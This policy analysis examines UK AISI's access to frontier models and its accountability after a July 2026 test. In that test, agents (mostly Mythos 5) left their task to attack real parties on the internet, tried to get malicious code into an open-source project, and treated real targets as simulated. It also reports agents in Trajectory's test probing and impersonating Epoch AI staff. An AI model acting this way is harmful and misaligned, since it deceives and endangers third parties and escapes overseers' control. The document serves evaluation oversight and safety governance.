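Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and supplied it only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never before bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) when releasing a model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access as quickly as possible. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the company gave no reason for leaving AISI out. AISI had caught the previous model, Mythos 5, using fake identities in a test in July, but Anthropic did not connect the two events.

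The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". OpenAI, at least, was still cooperating with AISI, which tested the company's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

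A senior American official gave Politico two explanations. The first was that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since every extra copy or account is another chance for a leak. The second was that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The second explanation is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier. American agencies may have already finished with that model, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

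Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have gone along with the request so far. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, also asked both companies for confirmation but had no answer by publication, so it is unclear whether OpenAI held anything back.

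On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed the story, American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and applied to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal because officials talked to newspapers. It is unclear from the reports whether AISI now receives models at the same time as American agencies or after them.

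Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from launch, and longer counting the weeks before launch when AISI would normally have tested it.

Losing access to Mythos 5.1 also mattered more than losing early access to the other models. AISI could examine the others once they went on general sale, but Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale. Anthropic had relaxed the model's safeguards for use by vetted organisations, all of them American, so AISI had no version to test.

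In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier", so a lack of goodwill at the company does not explain all this. Even a company that wants outside scrutiny may not want to quarrel with its own government over it, particularly a government that had shut down its two best models in June. AISI's access therefore depends on the developer's consent and, for American models, on whether the White House tolerates it.

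### How a developer can give access and still limit a test

Developers more often give testers too little time or too restricted a version of the model than refuse access outright. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) look separately at how long evaluators have, how far into the model they can see and what the developer tells them. Limits on any of these make testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and can also lead them to report one that isn't there.

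Time is the simplest limit on access. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI needs longer than that even to run its automated tests and properly check and write up the results. In under a week, testers can ask a model standard questions, but they will struggle to design new attacks, find out why a test failed and rerun it. The longest access in the paper's scheme is more than 20 working days.

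A delay can use up this time even if nobody refuses access. Ten days before the June order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the US government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Suppose a developer sets aside a month for outside testing. If American agencies go first and use the whole month, AISI can't start until launch day. If both governments test at the same time, each gets the full month. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, can evidently do this, because they tested two models jointly in late 2024.

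A developer may keep training a model after giving testers an early version, in which case the test results describe a version that nobody will use. The tested version also needs to stay available so that others can repeat the work.

AISI measures a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards separately, so it needs access to the model with and without them. Its cyber tests use models "with some safety filters disabled", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. If a developer supplies only the version with safeguards, the model may look safer than it is.

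Access to a model's inner workings varies more than anything else. With "black-box" access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely each possible next word was. "White-box" access lets testers examine the whole system and retrain it.

Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester with only black-box access would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with access to log-probabilities could calculate the probability of that exact answer directly. Retraining the model may also bring out a skill that it does not show in ordinary use or hides during a test.

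Internal documents show testers what the developer has already tried, so they can concentrate on what it missed. Without these documents, testers may be unable to tell whether the developer has published a typical result or its most flattering one.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels and suggest when each might be suitable.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Possible use |
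|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A very large advance, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Developers have some good reasons to refuse or delay access. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's secrets to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Other industries handle similar problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could do the same. These precautions would address a company's fear of leaks, but they may not sway a government that wants to see the model before other testers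 do.

### Would a British law have helped?

During the Lords debate in June, one member asked the government to give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. The minister gave the government's usual answer about existing regulators. Such a law could bar anyone from offering a new frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. This would be a market-access condition, which works because companies want British customers, so the state does not need power over a laboratory in California.

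Such a law would have been most useful against the kind of refusal that worried MPs in 2024, where a company simply preferred not to share its model. The company would have had to weigh that preference against its British sales.

A legal duty to let AISI test models before they are sold in Britain might also have helped in September 2026, because the White House had reportedly made a request, not issued an order. OpenAI and Anthropic could have cited the duty as a respectable reason to say no, or at least to ask for simultaneous testing. The White House would then have had to drop the matter or turn its request into a formal order.

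A formal order would have been open to challenge. American export law controls the "release" of technology to foreigners, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's essay says calling this a release is "a considerable stretch", but Lawfare found the legal framework for the June order at least plausible on its face. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the Commerce Department lifted it.

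But a court case takes months, and the June order took effect in an afternoon. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The White House could have issued a similar order in the same way in September. Anthropic would then have had to choose between facing criminal penalties in the United States for giving AISI the model and losing some British sales for withholding it.

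A developer facing that choice has little at stake in Britain. Suppose it earns 4% of its revenue there. If it kept its products off the British market for 17 days and lost every sale, it would lose less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Parliament could add a fine based on worldwide turnover, as it has in data protection law, but a large enough fine might persuade the company to leave Britain altogether. Parliament could also excuse companies that a foreign government had forbidden to cooperate, which would be fairer but would still leave AISI without the model.

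Much of the harm from a British ban would fall on Britain itself. Chatham House noted that the people who lost access to Mythos 5 under the June order included those defending computer networks in allied countries. A British ban would also cut off British defenders, while a criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital. Ministers would find it hard to sustain such a ban for long, and the companies would know this.

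A condition on sales would also not cover models that are not for sale. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so the law would not have applied to the model that AISI lacked access to. It also would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, although AISI now regards internal use as one of the earliest sources of danger.

The law would have more force over developers with more to lose in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British authority could demand documents there and question the staff who wrote them. However, its parent company is American and would still have to obey an order from the US government. Britain could also act with other large markets, such as the European Union, so that a developer that refused would have more to lose than if Britain acted alone.

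AISI might depend less on companies if it held its own copy of each model on British government computers. It could then test whenever it liked and for as long as it liked, with or without the safeguards. But handing over a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology under American law, according to Harvard Law Review, while the courts have yet to settle whether sending a model questions over the internet does. The US government could therefore forbid this arrangement more easily than it could forbid remote testing.

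A minister's lobbying ended the September episode, and a more durable remedy would probably also come from diplomacy. The letter of 26 June is a possible template, since it listed organisations that could receive Mythos 5 without a licence. Britain could ask for AISI to have a standing place on any such list, and for a promise that it can test at the same time as American agencies. A later administration could still withdraw that promise, but it would have to do so openly, and AISI would no longer have to wait for each launch to find out whether it still had access.

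## Who held the UK institute to account when its own test went wrong?

A developer that lends AISI a model with its safeguards off trusts AISI to contain it. In July 2026 AISI failed to contain AI agents during a test of hacking ability, and they acted without permission against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found no resulting harm but called the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action".

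The incident is a good test of self-regulation because AISI itself set the rules for the evaluation, applied them and investigated what went wrong. It had no product to protect, and few organisations knew more about what these models could do. A company with a launch date would find it harder to regulate itself in this way.

### The test and its aftermath

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It asked seven models to find a protected piece of data, in 122 runs overall. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

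The one-in-five rate for Mythos 5 is alarming, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the 19 actions came from a single long effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since some later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The agents' unsanctioned activity begins |
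| 28 July | AISI's security monitoring flags unusual data leaving a test system; staff stop every run within an hour |
| By 4 August | AISI notifies GitHub, the website where the agents had been active |
| 4 August | AISI publishes a summary and a technical report |
| August and September | AISI keeps its highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most evaluation activity |
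| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the model's behaviour |

AISI's shutdown was fast, taking one hour from the alert, but the agent had been at work for more than a day before anyone at AISI noticed. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that the main attempt lasted 34 hours.

### Who approved the settings?

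Two of AISI's choices made the incident possible. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. AISI described both choices as common practice. Anthropic, writing about four incidents in its own evaluations, agreed that this kind of test is normally run without cyber safeguards.

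AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas in Anthropic's four incidents a misconfiguration had connected the models. None of AISI's agents escaped from its sandbox, which is to its engineers' credit, and EDRM (2026), a legal-technology group, warns against confusing an escape with behaviour that goes beyond a task. But because the agents reached the public over a connection that AISI had decided to provide, the question is about management rather than engineering.

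AISI's summary does not say who made that decision. It says only that, for earlier models, "this risk trade-off was judged to be acceptable", not who judged it, when, or on what evidence. Perhaps nobody had to approve open internet access for this particular test in July, because it was standard in AISI's cyber evaluations at the time. AISI has since promised to make staff justify it rather than treat it as "a default". If nobody had to approve it, responsibility lies with whoever set the default, or with whoever was supposed to review it, if anyone was.

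Anthropic and OpenAI shared in the decision to test without filters. AISI can disable their filters because they have accepted it as a trusted testing partner, so they had agreed to unfiltered testing at least in general terms. It is unclear whether either company knew beforehand that its unfiltered model would also have an open internet connection.

### Why did nobody revisit the decision or watch the test?

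The AI Security Institute (AISI) admitted that it had not revisited its judgement "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It gave no reason, though it had published warnings itself. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had become faster. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it published its finding that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations. Both reports appear in its list of publications.

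In AISI's defence, a model that cheats inside a test is very different from one that deceives strangers outside it, and AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. But ministers rely on AISI to notice when old assumptions about models no longer hold. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except those in which it asked models to behave like attackers.

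The lack of live monitoring is harder to understand. AISI's security team noticed the traffic after the fact, through general monitoring. AISI conceded that a monitor built for this evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, but it did not explain why there wasn't one. It had the expertise to build one. In December 2025 it published a study of systems for detecting sabotage by AI coding agents, and on 23 July 2026, two days before the agents began to stray, it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. One possible explanation, which an outside reviewer could check, is that the people who studied monitors and the people who ran the cyber ranges worked in separate teams, and nobody had the job of connecting them.

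AISI also reported two mistakes in how it set the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going out of bounds. In others, the agent had what it needed and went out of bounds anyway, so the error doesn't explain every case. The second mistake was not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone, which AISI had omitted because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

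### What AISI changed

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It had made all three changes by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which describes them as the first phase of continuing work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber-security, supported AISI and also worked with it on how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

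These changes address the failings that AISI admitted. If they had been in place in July, they would probably have blocked the agents' connection, and a monitor would have alerted staff much earlier. Outsiders cannot judge how well the new controls work, but AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months to build them, while new models were arriving every few weeks.

AISI also said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic searched its records too, had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing of similar severity beyond the four incidents it already knew about. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

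### Who responded, and on whose terms?

Most of the known responses happened because AISI asked for them or carried them out itself.

| Body | Part in the response | Who set the terms |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Stopped the test, investigated, published, paused and resumed | AISI |
| GitHub | Confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service; helped to clean up and to notify users | GitHub for its rules; AISI and GitHub together for the clean-up |
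| NCSC | Supported AISI's security changes | AISI had already made the commitments |
| Anthropic | Analysed its own model's behaviour | Anthropic |
| METR | Named by AISI as the intended independent reviewer | AISI and METR, by negotiation |

GitHub was the only outside body that AISI recorded as finding a breach. It could do so because it had its own rules and could apply them without AISI's permission. The NCSC knows far more about cyber-security than most bodies that might have reviewed AISI, but it was helping with the repairs, and AISI itself announced the restart.

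AISI's summary mentions no minister, parliamentary committee, police force or data regulator, though any of them may have asked questions in private. Unlike METR, they have powers that do not depend on AISI's consent.

It is not obvious which minister should have answered for this test. AISI's practice of allowing open internet access developed under the science department, but the institute's move to the Cabinet Office started on 21 July, four days before the agents began to stray.

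Parliament's select committees can question ministers in public and invite AISI's directors to appear. The police would have had weaker grounds to act, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access they are causing is unauthorised, and AISI's staff did not know what the agent was doing. The Information Commissioner might have had a role if the agent handled personal data, since data protection law applies to government departments as well as companies.

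### Investigations of the model

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough work published since August. It rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 through it again, and asked the model about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

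Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model even when the model thought nobody was real, because a model that can convince itself that it is in a simulation could also do so in real use. This research is useful because a developer could otherwise use that belief to excuse the misbehaviour.

But Järviniemi and colleagues are AISI's own researchers, and they set out to explain only how the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) contributed to the incident. They refer readers elsewhere for AISI's security changes. Anthropic's assessment, published the same day, also examines what the incident reveals about the model. Each organisation described the other's analysis as independent. They did work separately, but AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model.

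AISI acknowledged that neither analysis excuses the failure of containment. In a post accompanying the research, AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". By that standard, the July environment was inadequate even for a better-behaved model, and the decision to use it needs its own investigation.

### METR's promised review

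On 4 August AISI announced that it intended to work with METR on "an independent third-party review" and that the two were still settling its scope. By 17 November, fifteen weeks later, AISI's list of publications included the security update and the research on Mythos 5 but no review by METR. METR does not appear to have published one elsewhere, and no agreed scope appears to be public. The review may still be under way, or it may have been finished but not published.

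METR can work quickly when it has access. On 26 August, two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

The review's scope matters as much as its date, because a review of the transcripts would mostly repeat what AISI has already done. To examine AISI's decisions, METR would need to see internal messages and risk assessments from before July, and to interview the people who ran the test and their managers. It could then establish whether anyone had questioned the open connection and who had the authority to close it. AISI can refuse METR's requests for any of this, just as a developer can refuse requests from AISI.

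METR is well qualified because it runs similar evaluations, but that also makes it a peer with an interest in how severely the public judges evaluators as a group. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, sets out conditions that would help. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the work. The signatories had AI companies in mind, but the same conditions would suit a review of AISI and would require METR and AISI to publish its scope.

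### What could the affected developer do?

The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it inside a secure environment. Neither had agreed to take part in a government experiment. AISI credited people like them with stopping the worst outcomes, and admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. This was a decent clean-up, but AISI's summary contains no apology and does not mention compensation or a way to complain.

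Other routes exist in principle. A claim for damages would need a loss, and AISI found no real-world harm, although the maintainer presumably lost some time and peace of mind. People in Britain can complain about a government department to the Parliamentary Ombudsman through their MP, but an open-source maintainer may live abroad and have no MP to ask. If the maintainer had accepted the code, its users could have suffered losses, and it is unclear how they would have recovered them from AISI.

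### Was AISI held to account?

Bovens's definition first requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct. AISI did most of this well. It published an account of the problem, with a technical report, within a week of discovering it. It disclosed faults that outsiders might never have found, such as the badly written instructions and the risk judgement it had not kept up to date. It had no statutory duty to publish any of this, whereas a company's lawyers and investors would have urged it to say less.

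AISI explained what happened better than it justified its decisions. It described the events in detail, but did not say who was responsible for the decisions or why nobody had reviewed them. It also presented the episode favourably, calling this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and the setting a controlled evaluation. But AISI was measuring hacking skill and found the behaviour by chance, through an alert designed for something else, and its control over the agents had failed.

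The forum must then be able to ask questions. The public could read AISI's account but had no right to answers about what it left out. AISI could also decline to answer journalists' questions. A minister or a select committee would have had more success getting answers, but AISI's account includes no such exchange.

Nobody with access to AISI's records has published a judgement of its decisions, though there was plenty of informal judgement of the event and the technology. The day after AISI's disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treated the incident as part of a growing problem of controlling AI agents.

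The only known consequence was the pause, which AISI imposed and lifted itself. AISI has not announced that anyone lost a post or a responsibility. In the following months, the Cabinet Office promoted Jade Leung to vice-chair, and the Budget put more money into frontier AI testing. There is no sign that the incident counted against AISI when ministers made these decisions.

Not punishing AISI may have been wise. Punishing it for a candid report would have taught the next evaluator to write a vaguer one, and the people who ran the test were following normal practice in their field. But a forum can choose leniency only after it has looked into the matter. It could also have acted without punishing anyone, for example by requiring AISI to get outside approval before it restarted the risky tests.

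AI developers are best placed to penalise AISI, because they can stop giving it access to their models. Anthropic left AISI out of its next Mythos release, five weeks after the incident, and gave no reason. A developer that withheld a model because it doubted AISI's security might have a legitimate concern, but it would also be penalising the body that tests its models.

On Bovens's looser reading of accountability, an informal duty to explain and bad publicity are enough. By that standard, AISI was accountable to the public and acquitted itself quite well. On the stricter reading, only AISI's relationship with its minister had every element of accountability. If the minister demanded an explanation and judged it, the public has not seen the result.

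### Standards for the testers

AISI wrote up its lessons for "other evaluators" in August. In October another evaluator had a similar accident. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, probed it for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they realised it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in all and reports that the agents reached no private data.

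Trajectory's case differed from AISI's because Trajectory was deliberately looking for misbehaviour, but both tests involved a live connection, a task that could seem impossible, and a lapse in supervision. Trajectory disclosed that its oversight had slipped when a manager went on medical leave. AISI's summary contains nothing so specific about its own staff. Trajectory's detail is more useful to other evaluators, who can guard against the same lapse by naming a deputy.

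Epoch published its own account, and the two reports appeared on the same day in November. Neely, a business adviser, argues that each side behaved well because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Still, readers can check one account against the other. In AISI's case, the target was a software maintainer, and most of what the public knows about the decisions behind the test comes from AISI.

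Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. AISI would have failed the first two in July. It didn't ask for the maintainer's consent because it didn't intend the agents to contact anyone. This suggests that a consent rule also needs containment, because an evaluator can protect people it doesn't plan to involve only by making sure the agent cannot reach them.

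The monitoring standard would need to specify how quickly monitoring must work, because AISI's monitoring in July worked only on the fourth day. AISI did much better on reporting, although a full report should also identify who authorised the risky settings, at least by job title.

*Securing AI testing environments*, government guidance published in Australia on 12 November, makes authorisation an explicit responsibility. It is written for the senior leaders who approve and govern tests of AI cyber skills, especially tests with reduced safeguards or network access. It tells them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and connections, to give it credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. AISI had relied on the model's training to keep the agents away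 from outsiders, and had not added a prompt telling them to stay away.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the Israeli security-testing company Irregular called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release tests. According to EDRM, Irregular operated the environments involved in incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and in another involving OpenAI's models. One firm's mistake can therefore affect several developers.

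All these standards are voluntary, and making them binding on private evaluators would take legislation or terms in the developers' contracts. But a minister could, without legislation, require AISI to follow Epoch's three standards, name an approver for every high-risk test and publish an outside review within a fixed time.

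## How have other research bodies policed their own dangerous work?

Other public research bodies set the safety rules for their own risky work before AISI did. In the United States, the main public funder of medical research wrote the rules for genetic engineering. The national public health agency ran laboratories that it also regulated, and the Energy Department still regulates safety at the nuclear weapons sites it owns. All three came under pressure to answer to outsiders, whose powers varied widely.

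### Gene research and the power of the grant

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences advised researchers to postpone certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They recommended matching the containment of each experiment to its suspected risk, as Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress.

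Fredrickson, NIH's director in 1976, was less sure than many people are that Asilomar proves scientists can regulate themselves. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that by the spring of that year the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", while opponents in several towns were pressing for local bans. NIH issued its guidelines that June, and the official text, the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, set stricter conditions than the Asilomar meeting had recommended.

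The guidelines were not law, but NIH made them binding on the research it supported. A scientist who ignored them could lose the grant, which would have ended the work in most university laboratories. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to researchers they funded. NIH used this power in 1981, when it took grant money away from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

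Universities also set up institutional biosafety committees to review experiments locally. Scientists had at first resisted local review because they did not want colleagues at their own university second-guessing their plans, and preferred to deal with NIH's staff. They came to regret this because NIH then had to approve every change to an ongoing project. Later versions of the guidelines gave more decisions to the local committees. By January 1980, many researchers using a common laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* had to notify only their local committee. In 1981, after representatives of these committees wrote to NIH, the agency exempted work with that strain altogether, which covered about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies.

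A local committee can visit the laboratory and knows who works there. But it belongs to an institution that wants the grant, so it has the same conflict of interest it is supposed to control.

### Why private laboratories fell outside the rules

NIH could not threaten to withdraw grants from companies it had never funded. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that extending the NIH guidelines to all American laboratories would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none reached a floor vote in either chamber. A more modest bill in 1980 would only have required companies and other laboratories not covered by the guidelines to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress did not act on it either.

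Johnson reported that most companies chose to follow the guidelines, but NIH could not punish one that stopped. Companies also had a reason to avoid NIH review, because NIH, as Fredrickson admitted, had only a limited ability to protect trade secrets in the documents they submitted.

Local law closed some of the gap, because a city ordinance, unlike a grant condition, can apply to a laboratory regardless of who funds it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the council allowed the work to resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than NIH's rules, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

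### Could the funder of the research also oversee it?

Critics objected that NIH was both promoting recombinant DNA research and deciding how dangerous it was. An agency whose reputation rests on discoveries has a reason to approve the experiments that might produce them.

NIH's early mistakes, however, suggest the opposite. Molecular biologists drafted the guidelines without enough advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely the common *E. coli* strain was to cause an epidemic. The first version was therefore too strict in places. It also had no procedure for revision, so the rules hardly changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

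The loosening of the rules after 1978 is harder to judge, because many scientists had come to believe that the early fears were exaggerated but also stood to benefit from weaker rules. In 1981 two of them proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's advisory committee debated this for months before voting 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

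By then the government had made the committee less dependent on NIH. The health secretary had taken over appointing its members from NIH's director, and in December 1978 the committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. Anyone proposing a change to the guidelines had to publish it at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. NIH's director still made the final decision, so the conflict of interest remained, but outsiders could see the proposal, the arguments and the vote. There is no comparable public record of AISI's decision to give its test agents open internet access.

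### Anthrax at the Centers for Disease Control

The gene-splicing rules dealt with mostly hypothetical dangers, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, works with organisms that are known to kill people.

On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a high-containment laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta treated samples of eight dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, with chemicals meant to kill them. The scientist was testing a faster way to identify anthrax in an emergency. The scientist put a little of each sample on a plate to check for growth, saw none after 24 hours, and moved the rest to laboratories where staff wore less protection.

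The method came from colleagues who had used it on a different bacterium, *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells. The colleagues had also waited 48 hours before declaring a sample dead. Published papers recommended filtering anthrax samples to remove the spores, but neither the scientist nor the supervisor knew of these papers.

CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates in an autoclave after the first day, but had trouble opening its door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, a second scientist came to dispose of them and saw anthrax growing. According to the agency's internal review (CDC 2014), nobody would have known about the mistake if the autoclave door had opened.

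CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told a congressional committee that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. By the end of June, CDC had concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Nobody fell ill, and the danger was probably slight, because the samples that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, whereas the plated samples had spent only ten minutes. In a later experiment, four colonies grew from 50,000 spores treated for 24 hours.

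The internal review put most of the blame on the lack of a written plan that senior staff had checked. It also found that nobody was clearly in charge of the response during the first week.

The same laboratory had made a very similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories, believing it was dead. It then introduced new safeguards, but wrote them for DNA samples. The 2014 experiment used proteins, so staff did not apply them. Frieden, in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, admitted that the agency had never effectively addressed "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety".

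Outsiders had noticed some of what CDC missed. One of the laboratories that received the 2006 samples tested them on arrival and found the live anthrax. In May 2014 an Agriculture Department laboratory discovered that CDC had sent it a flu culture contaminated with the deadly H5N1 strain. It told the CDC laboratory responsible, but Frieden did not hear until July. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar problem across the government in March 2016. Departments relied on inspections to oversee their high-containment laboratories but did not routinely pass the findings to senior officials.

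### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014, while CDC was still dealing with the anthrax incident, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist clearing out a shared cold room on the NIH campus near Washington found 12 unclaimed cardboard boxes. They held 327 glass vials. Six were labelled as smallpox, and CDC later confirmed that they contained the virus.

Vials of smallpox labeled 1946 to 1964 were found in boxes in an FDA laboratory room, although only two places in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, should have held the virus. FDA (2016) traced the lapse to a simple failure of management: no single person was responsible for the contents of the room. The FDA missed two good opportunities to make a complete inventory of its laboratories, in 1980, when the world declared smallpox eradicated, and in 2003, when new federal rules on dangerous pathogens took effect.

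The scientist found the vials at about 12.30 pm, and the NIH official responsible for such material heard about them at about 5.30 pm. A senior FDA researcher then carried the box to another building by hand, which broke the rules on packaging.

NIH's director appointed a panel of seven specialists to review the incident. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* lists missed opportunities to find the vials and confusion over which duties belonged to NIH and which to the FDA, its tenant. The panel could not establish who had owned the vials, but judged the response effective overall. Its members came from outside NIH, but NIH chose them and set their questions. AISI's planned review by METR has the same weakness, though NIH's panel did at least publish its findings.

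### Who inspects the inspector?

CDC also runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. The programme regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and laboratories that do this work must register, accept inspections and follow its rules. It also oversees the two agencies' own laboratories.

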